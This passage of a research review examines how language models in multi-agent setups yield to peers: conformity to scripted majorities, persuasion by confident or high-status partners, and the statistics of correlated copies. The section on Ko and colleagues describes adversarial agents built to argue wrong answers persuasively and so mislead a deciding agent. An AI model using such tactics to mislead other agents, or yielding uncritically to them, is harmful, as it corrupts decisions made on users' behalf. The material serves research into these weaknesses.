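In Hu and Qu's study, unanimous peers misled and corrected the models about equally when compared with a plain request to double-check. Compared with a split panel, they corrected the models far more than they misled them, the opposite of what Qu and colleagues found. An important difference is that the wrong peers in Qu and colleagues' split panel scattered their votes, whereas those in Hu and Qu's all chose the wrong option the model had found most plausible. Hu and Qu's split panel alone produced harmful revisions in 45.1 per cent of cases, so a unanimous panel had less room to increase them.

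In the unanimous condition, the wrong peers were also more persuasive because they backed the most plausible error. When Hu and Qu instead chose the wrong option at random, harmful revision under named peers fell from 66.8 to 61.2 per cent.

A stricter control removed the peers but kept their answers, repeating "The answer is X" six times in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Harmful revision was 66.5 per cent and beneficial revision 63.1 per cent, almost exactly the same as with named peers. When the repeated letter matched none of the options, harmful revision was only 15.2 per cent, so the models were not just reacting to extra text. In these small models, most of what looks like peer influence seems to come from reading a possible answer several times, whether or not a peer gave it.

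Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked models for answers of one to three sentences and included a proper no-peer baseline. They still found that wrong peers misled models much more than correct peers helped them, so the choice of baseline cannot explain every finding of this kind. However, correct peers can improve only the answers that started out wrong, so they have less room to help when a model does well alone.

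Hussain and Nielbo found that peers corrected their 23 larger models more often than they misled them. Four unanimous correct peers corrected 59.6 per cent of wrong answers on MMLU, 70.0 per cent on GPQA and 94.3 per cent on SimpleQA. Four wrong peers overturned a smaller share of correct answers on every benchmark (22.8 per cent on MMLU). The experiment did not test how often models change their answers when asked again without peers, so some of the changes in both directions may have had nothing to do with peers.

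Part of the gap probably arises because models tend to have less knowledge about the questions they get wrong, and so have less reason to keep their answers. Models with higher accuracy on MMLU yielded less to wrong peers but also accepted fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.42).

### Copies that disagree on their own

Hao and colleagues used answers that copies of a model had actually given. Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these went on to the next stage. That gave 5,200 first answers to track, five for each question.

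Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. When it reconsidered alone, it changed 37.0 per cent of its answers. When it saw the other four copies' answers, it changed 46.9 per cent, and when it also saw their reasoning, it changed 50.6 per cent.

Seeing peers' answers seems to add only ten points, but this difference understates their influence, because different answers may change in the two conditions. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at the 3,277 answers that had not changed when the copy reconsidered alone. After seeing its peers' answers, the copy adopted one of them in 960 of these cases, or 29.3 per cent. It corrected an error in 349 cases, gave up a correct answer in 295, and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 316.

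The 29.3 per cent is an imperfect measure of peer influence, because each copy reconsidered its answer alone only once. GPT-4o can answer the same prompt differently, so some answers may have stayed the same in that check by chance. If one of them later happened to change to a peer's answer, the method counted it as adoption. The method also doesn't measure any influence on the answers that it filtered out as unstable.

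### Comparing answers with equal support

Of the 3,277 stable answers, 1,466 were right and 1,811 wrong. Peers overturned 295 of the right answers (20.1 per cent) and corrected 349 of the wrong ones (19.3 per cent). The rates were nearly equal, and corrections outnumbered new errors because more of the stable answers were wrong.

However, in 891 of the 1,811 wrong cases no peer had the correct answer, so the copy could not have adopted it from them. In the other 920 cases, it adopted the correct answer 37.9 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates correction, because right answers usually had more support from peers. Three of the four peers agreed with the copy in about half of the right cases, but in fewer than a third of the 920 wrong ones. The table compares answers with equal support.

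| Peers who shared the copy's first answer | Right answers lost to a peer's wrong one | Wrong answers replaced by a peer's right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% of 98 | 60.1% of 178 |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% of 238 | 47.9% of 219 |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% of 362 | 34.0% of 253 |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% of 768 | 18.9% of 270 |

When Hao and colleagues weighted the rows to give both groups the same mix of support, copies adopted a correct answer in 33.1 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 24.4 per cent. The difference was 8.75 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.3 to 13.4. When copies also read their peers' reasoning, the difference was almost the same, at 8.3 points.

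In the top row, by contrast, a copy that no peer agreed with was more likely to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The gap widened when copies read their peers' reasoning, with 95.9 per cent of right answers lost and 75.8 per cent of wrong ones corrected. These are the smallest groups in the table. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because four peers who all disagree with a right answer must all be wrong, while some of those who disagree with a wrong answer may be wrong too.

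Hao and colleagues also varied the number of correct peers. They selected 250 questions that a copy had answered wrongly and not corrected when it reconsidered alone, then constructed the answers of four peers. The copy's accuracy was 5.6 per cent when no peer was correct, 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. One correct peer helped very little against three who agreed on a wrong answer, and most of the improvement came once the correct answer was no longer in the minority.

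### Why the two studies differ

The two studies are closest when no peer supports the first answer. In these cases, Hao and colleagues found a harmful rate of 68.4 per cent and a beneficial rate of 60.1 per cent, while Qu and colleagues' unanimous panels produced rates of 62.9 and 51.5 per cent. The studies used different models and questions, but both found a somewhat higher harmful rate than beneficial rate. Only 98 of the 1,466 right answers among the GPT-4o copies had no peer support, whereas Qu and colleagues created this condition in every trial with a unanimous wrong panel.

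When all five copies in a real panel make the same mistake, none of them can correct it, a problem that scripts can hide. Hao and colleagues left such questions out of the second stage because the copies had not disagreed, but their totals imply that these questions account for nearly half of all wrong first answers. The 8.75-point advantage therefore applies only when at least one copy has found the right answer.

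Question difficulty affects the rates at least as much as the number of opponents does. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions that it and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, most of them presumably easy. With three constructed peers supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right one, GPT-4o gave up its correct answer in only 5.05 per cent of 14,055 cases. On the questions that had divided its copies, it gave up 41.6 per cent of right answers that had one supporter and three opponents. A rate measured only on disputed questions would greatly overstate how often GPT-4o gives up correct answers in general.

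The choice of model matters as well. Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models and datasets, for eight combinations in all. There were at least as many corrections as new errors in every combination, but only the main GPT-4o experiment had enough cases to rule out an even split. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 40 corrections and 39 new errors, and Qwen3-Plus had 39 and 37.

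Qu and colleagues' experiment shows that six unanimous wrong answers, given without reasons, can overturn most of a small model's correct answers. It does not establish that models are generally easier to mislead than to correct, because the gap between the two effects depends on the mixed panel and varies widely between the four models. Hao and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim in the other direction. When copies of GPT-4o disagree, at least one is right, and both answers start with equal support, a copy is more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it.

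This advantage does not guarantee much improvement. On the disputed questions, only 36.9 per cent of GPT-4o's first answers were right, so there were many more errors to correct than right answers to lose. Even so, seeing the peers' answers raised accuracy to only 44.5 per cent, 2.3 points more than the 42.2 per cent a copy reached by reconsidering alone.

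## How far can one confident partner sway a model?

One peer that disagrees and gives a reason can often reverse a model's answer, although this depends more on which model reads the reason than on which one wrote it. Most of the peers described so far gave only an answer, and much of their influence came from their number or from repetition. A lone partner has neither advantage, so it can influence an instance only through what it writes or how the prompt describes it, such as by a job title or a history of correct answers.

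### One exchange with a dissenting peer

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired up seven open-weight models: two sizes each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no, and whether a comment was sarcastic or literal.

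Each model first labelled every item ten times on its own, giving a short explanation each time. The experimenters then chose items that two models had labelled differently. They showed one model, the listener, its own label and explanation next to the other model's, and had it label the item again ten times.

Persuasion is measured as the change in how often the listener chose the peer's label, a shift like the one Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used. If a listener working alone never called a comment sarcastic, but did so in eight runs out of ten after reading a peer's response, the shift is 0.8. Averaging the positive shifts gives an influence score between 0 (no effect) and 1 (complete reversal). Negative shifts, in which the listener moved further from the peer's label, go into a separate "backfiring" score.

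Most influence scores exceeded 0.5, and many exceeded 0.75. The scores do not measure how often a typical disagreement changes an answer, because the average gives rare combinations of consistent and wavering models the same weight as common ones.

The scores varied more between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). Gemma-27B was the most easily persuaded model on all three tasks, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.89, yet it was also among the more persuasive speakers. The model gpt-oss-20b was both persuasive and stable. On the sarcasm task it scored 0.28 as a listener, the lowest of any model, and between 0.53 and 0.89 as a speaker, depending on the listener.

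### Why certainty and size were poor guides

Laustsen and colleagues found that models that answered more consistently tended to be easier to sway, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between consistency and susceptibility. Gemma-27B gave the same label in all ten runs on about 98 per cent of the sarcasm items, and it was the easiest to persuade. The model gpt-oss-20b gave different labels across runs on 58 per cent of the items, and it was the hardest to persuade.

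This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that models yield less on questions where their original answer had a high probability. Part of the explanation is that consistency is a poor measure of knowledge. For 92 per cent of the sarcasm items, Gemma-27B chose one particular label every time, although the two labels are about equally common in the data. Its consistency came mainly from a strong bias towards that label, and a peer's explanation could easily overcome that bias.

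Ten runs are also too few to separate strong preferences from very strong ones. A model that gives an answer with a probability of 97 per cent will repeat it in all ten runs about three times out of four, so it will usually look as certain as a model that always gives that answer. Zhu and colleagues read the probabilities directly. The new result therefore shows that repeating an answer is weak evidence that a model will resist being swayed, but it does not show that uncertainty is irrelevant.

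Size did not reliably predict persuasion either. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small Llama and Gemma models persuaded the large ones at least as well as the large ones persuaded them. Small Qwen models were less effective at persuading their larger counterpart.

The experiment also compared disagreements between copies of a model with disagreements between different models. On the sarcasm task, gpt-oss-20b had an influence score of 0.67 when it read a copy and an average of 0.14 when it read other models. However, copies can disagree only on items where the model's own answers vary, while different models can also disagree on items where each answers consistently. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of how unsure the listener is.

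### Keeping an earlier answer in view

Qwen-72B seemed unusually resistant to persuasion. When it read Llama-70B's opposing view on sarcasm, the influence score was only 0.13. When the opposing view backfired, Qwen-72B moved away from Llama-70B's label by an average of 0.58. The main reason was Qwen-72B's own earlier answer. When Laustsen and colleagues deleted that answer and its explanation from the prompt, the influence score rose to 0.76 and the backfiring almost disappeared.

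The apparent reaction against the peer may therefore be an instance returning to an answer already in its context. A no-peer control, in which Qwen-72B reread only its own answer, would have settled this, but the experiment did not include one. The effect also varies between models, since deleting Llama-70B's earlier answer left its influence score unchanged at 0.53.

Batra and colleagues tested more directly how much an instance's earlier answer influences it, using three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They swapped two responses in the prompt without changing their wording, so that a peer's response appeared as the instance's own previous opinion and vice versa. Labelling a response as the instance's own multiplied the odds that the instance would give that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, while moving the response to another position had almost no effect.

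A system built from several instances removes a source of resistance when it shows a peer's answer to a fresh instance, so the same model may look independent in one system and suggestible in another.

### What the partner writes

A confident message usually contains an answer, some reasons, and wording that makes both sound certain. Batra and colleagues separated the effects of the answer and the reasoning by deleting one or the other from disagreeing peers' messages. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds that the instance would adopt it by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the reasoning contributed 69 per cent of the combined effect.

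Better or fuller reasoning seems to explain some of gpt-oss-20b's success as a speaker. Its explanations averaged 23 words, against 7 for Llama-70B's, which often did little more than restate the label. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two models' explanations and labels, so that each model read its own reasoning as the peer's. Llama-70B's influence score fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and gpt-oss-20b's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to the longer explanations, whoever appeared to have written them. The test does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

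In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were harder to persuade away from their initial answers. But these models also became much more persuasive when other models could read their working.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the length of peers' responses. In their experiments, a *representative agent* reads the answers and reasons of five peers and then makes the final decision, as an assistant might after consulting others on a user's behalf. Some peers answer honestly, and the rest are adversaries instructed to defend a particular wrong answer.

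A lone adversary usually did little harm when its argument was one sentence long. With GPT-4o in every role, accuracy on science, mathematics and engineering questions was 53.8 per cent with five honest peers, 51.0 per cent when one of the five was an adversary, and 19.5 per cent when all five were. One adversary lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini by only 0.2 points on questions about race whose correct answer was "unknown". The four honest peers presumably help, because a lone adversary has to outweigh both them and the representative's own knowledge. In Laustsen's pairs, the listener had only its own earlier answer to weigh against the peer.

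Longer arguments made a lone adversary more effective, mainly on questions where the text states the answer outright. Ko and colleagues used short stories from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one story, a man has just started receiving counselling at a crisis centre, and a woman who is an experienced therapist was able to help. The question is which of them provides counselling. An adversary argued in five sentences that the story was inconclusive, and the representative agreed, although the other peers had given the right answer in short replies.

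On stories of this type, lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered the accuracy of a representative running Qwen2.5-14B by about 10 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the same change lowered accuracy by no more than 2.7 points in any group of subjects. Ko and colleagues conclude that a wordy peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries, but their figures offer little support for this outside the BBQ stories. Longer arguments also contain more reasons, and the researchers did not test a version lengthened only with padding, so their results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added reasons.

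More capable adversaries also did more damage. When a single Qwen2.5-14B adversary replaced a Qwen2.5-7B one, a representative running Qwen2.5-7B lost a further 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.1 points on choosing the right software tool. The paper calls this "perceived expertise", although the prompt never described the adversaries as experts and only their arguments differed. A larger model may be better at making up a case for an answer someone else chose, which could explain why size mattered here but was a poor guide to persuasiveness when models defended their own answers.

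The evidence that style matters is weaker. Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to present themselves as credible experts, to argue from logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-14B, claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on BBQ stories that leave the answer open. The comparison probably understates the effect of assertive wording, because the ordinary adversaries were already told to sound persuasive, authoritative or impossible to doubt. The earlier tests of confident wording with scripted peers also gave conflicting results.

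All these figures come from one round of reading, but a partner can also keep arguing. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to mislead GPT-4o over several turns, after which its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 27.3 per cent.

### Rank, professional status and track record

A developer can also describe a peer by its rank, profession, past performance or kinship with the instance reading the description. Qu and colleagues tested rank by labelling one of their six scripted peers "team leader", "research director" or similar. In the mixed panel, the label raised harmful revision from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7 to 30.4 per cent. It added only 2 to 3 points when the panel was unanimous.

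Qu and colleagues also increased the number of labelled peers from one to five. Models then switched to the labelled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. They take this as evidence that authority labels can sway models toward either right or wrong answers. However, the peers without labels always gave the opposing answer, so five labels also meant a majority of five to one. Because the increase reflects both authority and numbers, the 5-point rise from a single label is a better estimate of the effect of authority alone.

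Batra and colleagues compared the effects of a peer's professional status and track record. A model instance read its own earlier argument and a peer's opposing argument. A note described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how each change in the note multiplied the odds that the instance would choose the peer's answer over its own.

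| Change in the peer's description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record → strong record | × 1.75 | × 2.40 | × 6.72 |
| Member of the public → professor | × 1.08 | × 1.01 | × 2.21 |
| No description → professor with a poor record | × 0.82 | × 0.37 | × 0.38 |

If an instance were otherwise equally likely to choose either answer, replacing the peer's poor record with a strong one would raise the probability of choosing the peer's answer to 64 per cent in Qwen, 71 per cent in Llama and 87 per cent in Gemma. Replacing the member of the public with a professor would make it 52, 50 and 69 per cent, respectively.

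A partner's record mattered more than its status in all three models, and status had almost no effect in two of them, Qwen and Llama. A poor record also cancelled the advantage of a title. In Llama, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a member of the public with an equally poor one. The ratio between the two effects depends on the wording, because "strong" and "poor" are opposite extremes and explicitly describe performance on similar questions, whereas a title is only indirect evidence of it.

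### When yielding is a mistake

A cue is evidence that a peer is right only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose that an instance answers a share *p* of some kind of question correctly and its peer answers a share *q* correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When the two disagree, the odds that the peer is right rather than the instance are

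[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)].

The instance should switch only if *q* is greater than *p*. If the instance is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of a peer with 90 per cent accuracy, equal for a peer with 80 per cent, and 8 to 3 against a peer with 60 per cent. The peer's apparent certainty should affect the decision only if the peer sounds more certain when it is right.

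A track record on similar questions is a direct estimate of *q*. Raising that estimate from 60 to 90 per cent should multiply the odds by six. Batra and colleagues attached no percentages to their descriptions, but by this standard the increases they measured, from 1.75 to 6.72 times, do not look excessive. False descriptions are the danger, because an instance usually cannot check the record of a peer described in a prompt, and an invented record can sway it as much as a real one.

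Status is harder to assess. Professors are probably right more often than the general public about their own field, so a model trained on human writing has some reason to take titles into account. That reason disappears when a developer labels one of several copies of a model "research director", because the copies have identical weights and the label adds no knowledge. The labels in Qu and colleagues' experiment were equally uninformative, so the results show that models can follow such labels, but not that deferring to earned titles would lower accuracy.

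*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* describes 1,280 simulations in which groups of models exchanged views on 20 medical statements. Giving the models different roles had little effect on the group's consensus, but introducing models with specialist training more than doubled how far that consensus shifted. This suggests that real differences between models influence a group more than assigned roles do. The comparison covers only influence, so it does not establish that the specialists were right.

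A peer's size can also help indicate how much weight to give its answer, since larger models in a family generally have more knowledge. In Laustsen's experiment, small models gained more accuracy from reading large models' output than large models gained from reading theirs, even though large models were not reliably more persuasive. An instance that gives small and large peers equal weight therefore ignores useful information. Reading a peer's output improved performance mainly on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally lowered it on sentiment, the easiest.

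Length and assertive wording are poor evidence because any model can produce them as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Reasons are more useful, but only if the instance checks them. In the counselling example, the five-sentence argument contained a claim that the representative could have tested against a two-sentence story. Switching would have been reasonable if the claim had held up, but the representative made the mistake of switching because the argument was longer than the others.

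### Rapport built over earlier rounds

A partner can also gain influence by having agreed with an instance before. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz contest. The prompt contains earlier questions, the model's own answers and the answers of one or more peers, followed by a new question. The benchmark sets a "trust level" from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of earlier rounds in which the peers gave the same answer as the model. Because this measures agreement rather than accuracy, it is closer to rapport than to the track record in Batra's experiment.

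A history of agreement made Qwen2.5-14B more likely to follow its peers, whether they were right or wrong. As past agreement rose from 0 to 100 per cent, harmful revision, from a right answer to a wrong one, rose from 32.5 to 46.0 per cent when the peers gave the most plausible wrong answer, and from 26.4 to 48.8 per cent when they gave the least plausible one. Beneficial revision, from a wrong answer to the right one, rose only from 67.1 to 72.5 per cent when the peers gave the correct answer. Past agreement also made shared errors harder to correct. When the peers repeated the model's wrong answer, it found the right one in 9.2 per cent of cases if they had always disagreed with it before, and in 2.9 per cent if they had always agreed.

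Past agreement is some evidence of accuracy if the instance is usually right. Suppose it answered 80 per cent of the earlier questions correctly. A peer that agreed every time was also right on 80 per cent of them, while a peer that disagreed every time was right on at most 20 per cent. In a new disagreement, the first peer is about as likely to be right as the instance, so switching roughly half the time is no worse than never switching. The instance is at least 16 times as likely to be right as the second peer, yet Qwen2.5-14B still abandoned between a quarter and a third of its correct answers when the peer had always disagreed with it before.

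## What is a copy's agreement worth, and do models weigh copies correctly?

Six peers who agree provide six pieces of evidence only if each could have been wrong without the others. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a question that misleads one of them will often mislead the rest. Their agreement is therefore worth less than agreement among independent peers, and simple probability gives an idea of how much less.

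### Six opinions, or one repeated six times

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, which seem equally likely beforehand. An instance that gets 80 per cent of such questions right chooses A. Six peers, each right 70 per cent of the time, all choose B. An answer from a source that is right with probability *p* multiplies that answer's odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the instance's own answer multiplies the odds of A by 4, and each peer's answer multiplies the odds of B by 7/3.

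If the peers reached their answers independently, their factors multiply, and B leads by

(7/3)⁶ ÷ 4 ≈ 40 to 1.

The instance should switch, even though it is more reliable than any one of its peers. If all six are repeating a single opinion, however, the factor of 7/3 counts only once, and A still leads by

4 ÷ (7/3) ≈ 1.7 to 1.

The instance may see the same six lines of text in both cases. Whether it should defer depends on how reliable its peers are compared with itself and how they reached their answers, and it can't learn either from the answers alone.

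When peers are independent, a single additional peer can change the right response. In this example, A is still ahead with one peer, but B is ahead by 1.4 to 1 with two. A model that reverses its choice when a second peer is added, as GPT-6 Sol did when choosing between "breathtaking" and "spectacular", is therefore not necessarily showing bad judgement.

Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. A standard way to place them is the *effective number of independent votes*,

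n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where *n* is the number of peers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one peer's mistake tells us nothing about whether another is also mistaken, and 1 if the peers are always right or wrong together.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives it for language models. If each answer is right with probability *s*, the share of right answers among *n* independent ones has a variance of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. Correlated errors cancel less, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the number of independent answers that would be equally noisy.

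Six copies give 1.7 effective votes when the correlation *r* between them is 0.5, and 1.1 when it is 0.9. Adding copies helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 1.1 for 0.9. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows similarly that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

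In the example, the evidence favors B once the instance faces the equivalent of more than 1.6 independent votes. Six copies with a correlation of 0.5 count for slightly more than that, and six with a correlation of 0.9 count for much less. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact for a group's average accuracy but not for a unanimous verdict. If the peers repeat one opinion on half of all questions and judge independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but the evidence favors A by 1.5 to 1. If the correlation arises because the peers find the same questions hard, the evidence may favor B by 1.2 to 1. Both ratios are close to even and far from 40 to 1.

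The small models in Hu and Qu's experiment don't seem to distinguish several opinions from one repeated opinion, since unattributed repetition swayed them about as much as six named peers did.

### Juries and cascades

The hope that many voters will outperform one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a majority vote between two answers. If the voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Seven voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 87 per cent of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

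Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption. From assumptions they consider defensible, they prove the more modest theorem that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of language models falls short of Condorcet's ideal. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. All nine were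 wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Some of those 51 answers may have been defensible, because people also disagreed about many of the items. But since the panel's members departed from the human majority together, their agreement is only limited evidence of what that majority thinks.

Errors are even more correlated among judges from the same model family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges and found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. At these correlations, six judges from one family would be worth 1.6 independent votes, and six from different families would be worth 2.2.

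These correlations exist before the judges read each other's output. Communication can add to them, even when every participant behaves sensibly. Suppose six peers answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers and has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time.

1. The first peer's evidence points to B, so it answers B.
2. The second peer's evidence also points to B, so it answers B. (With evidence for A, it would have faced a tie and, let us assume, trusted its own evidence.)
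3. The third peer's evidence points to A. Two earlier votes outweigh one piece of contrary evidence, so it answers B.
4. The fourth peer should realise that the third would have answered B whatever its evidence. It therefore learns nothing from the third answer, faces the same two votes, and answers B as well.

Everyone after that does the same. Economists call this an *information cascade*. However long the run of Bs becomes, it contains the evidence of only two peers, because an agent that adopts the majority's answer "adds a vote without adding evidence", as Soffer and colleagues put it. The run is right 84 per cent of the time, whereas six independent Bs would be right 99.4 per cent. The third peer made the best choice it could, but that choice hid its evidence for A from everyone who followed.

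### Copies that have read the same text

Copies with the same context differ only through the random sampling of words, so for one copy, reading the others' answers is like answering the same question again.

Bay and Yearick analysed records of two Llama 3 models answering each problem in a mathematics set 10,000 times. The correlation in correctness between two answers to the same problem was 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 answers to one problem were worth about two independent answers for estimating a model's average accuracy.

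Nearly all of this correlation arose because some problems were harder than others. On any single problem, the answers behaved like independent draws from a fixed distribution. Adding copies therefore shows more precisely which answer the model gives most often, but not whether that answer is right.

The correct answer can often appear among a model's attempts without winning the vote. In another set of records, the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The correct answer appeared at least once on 88 per cent of the problems but was the most common answer on only 45 per cent. After about 64 answers, further ones hardly changed the vote.

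Suppose an instance answers A and six real copies with the same context answer B. If the instance had no prior information about how often the model answers B, this split makes it 96 per cent likely that B is the more common of the two answers. The instance's own A was probably a chance result. It came from the same distribution as the other answers, so it deserves no extra weight, and switching is usually sensible. For Llama-3.2-1B, a single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the most common answer.

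But the instance should not treat B as confirmed. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, polling a thousand copies would only make the error look more certain.

The table gives a worked example, including cases where the copies agree with the instance. It uses Bay and Yearick's model, which represents differences in difficulty by giving each question its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The question has two options, and the instance and all six peers are each right 70 per cent of the time on average. Where errors are correlated, the correlation is 0.5.

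| Six unanimous peers | They agree with the instance: odds that the shared answer is right | They oppose the instance: odds that the peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 377 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| Copies of a different model, with errors unrelated to the instance's | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Copies of the instance, with the same context | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The instance alone has odds of 2.3 to 1 of being right. Agreement from six of its own copies roughly doubles these odds, while agreement from six copies of an equally accurate but unrelated model multiplies them by almost five. An unrelated model is therefore much more useful than more copies for confirming an answer.

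In this calculation, peers that disagree with the instance carry the same weight whether they are its own copies or another model's. The instance's answer cancels out one equally reliable peer, and the other five add little because they tend to be right or wrong together. The odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 67 per cent, slightly less than the model's average accuracy on all questions. With a correlation of 0.9, the odds would fall to 1.1 to 1, which is close to even.

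The figures depend on the assumed correlation. Bay and Yearick's estimates come from old models and mathematics problems, and they cover a whole set of questions, including very easy ones. Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which three copies had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, the three copies were worth 1.7 to 2.1 independent voters, depending on the model. Letting them read each other's answers removed most of the remaining independence.

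### Why scripted peers break the inference

None of this reasoning applies to invented copies. Experimenters usually choose the peers' answer because it is wrong, whereas real copies give the answers the model tends to produce.

The difference is especially clear in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, which used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone and in which the models always chose their most probable next word. Real copies given the same question alone would have repeated the correct answer, so seven could not have agreed on a wrong one. Even with random word choice, a model that answers correctly 97 per cent of the time would give six wrong answers in a row less than once in a billion attempts.

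An instance that had access to its own answer probabilities could detect the deception. If six supposed copies gave an answer it would almost never give, it should conclude that they had a different context or were not copies. But the instance has only one answer of its own, which does not show whether the model would give that answer 97 per cent of the time or 55. Scripted experiments therefore measure how models respond to a false description of their peers, and a model that does badly in them might still weigh real copies well. Hao and colleagues' study of GPT-4o is better evidence of how a model weighs real copies, because its copies actually produced the conflicting answers.

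### Copies that have read something else

A copy with a different context may know something the instance does not. Suppose, in the opening example, a single copy has run a test that gives the correct result 95 per cent of the time, and the result was B. The result favours B by 19 to 1. The instance favoured A by 4 to 1, so B is now ahead by almost 5 to 1. One copy with a test result can count for more than six that have only thought about the same question.

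When a copy reports a test result to another instance, their identical weights do not make the test less reliable, because the test's errors don't come from the weights. The shared weights can still matter if the copy misunderstands the result in a way that the other instance would too. If six copies report the same test, or have all read the same web page, their reports are one piece of evidence.

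A different context can also make a copy's answer less reliable. The context may include a false document, or a user may have insisted on B until the copy agreed. An instance that receives only the letter B cannot tell whether it came from one of these cases or from a reliable test. The instance needs to see what the copy saw, or at least a description it can check, so that it can judge the evidence directly instead of deciding how far to trust the copy.

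### Majorities from a model's own group

By this standard, a peer's group should matter only if it indicates how accurate the peer is or whose errors it shares. Soffer and colleagues tested whether models treat it this way. The prompt told the model which group it belonged to, and each of seven peers, all giving the same wrong answer, had a group label next to its reply. There were three ways of dividing the groups:

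- **Colours:** the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and put the peers in Group Blue or Group Green, without saying what the groups meant.
- **AI or human:** the prompt called the model an AI assistant and described the peers as AI assistants or human participants.
- **Model family:** the prompt named the model's real family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen) and described the peers as members of that family or as GPT models.

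The table shows how often the 12 models gave up a correct answer for the majority's wrong one, averaged over nine tasks. Without labels, they did so in 13.3 per cent of trials.

| Type of label | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% (no significant change) |
| Model family | 16.4% (no significant change) | 6.9% |
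| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The family result is the most relevant to copies, although a peer from the same family may be a model of a different size rather than a copy. A same-family label raised conformity by 3.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.7). Ten of the 12 models conformed more, but the smallest Llama, by far the most conforming model without labels, conformed less. Excluding it makes the average rise significant, but a finding that depends on excluding one model is weak. There is firmer evidence that models follow a majority labelled as their own family more often than one labelled as GPT models. The difference was 9.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.8 to 12.1).

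The models clearly discounted all outsiders except human majorities. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to take people seriously, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case a "human" label would add nothing. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

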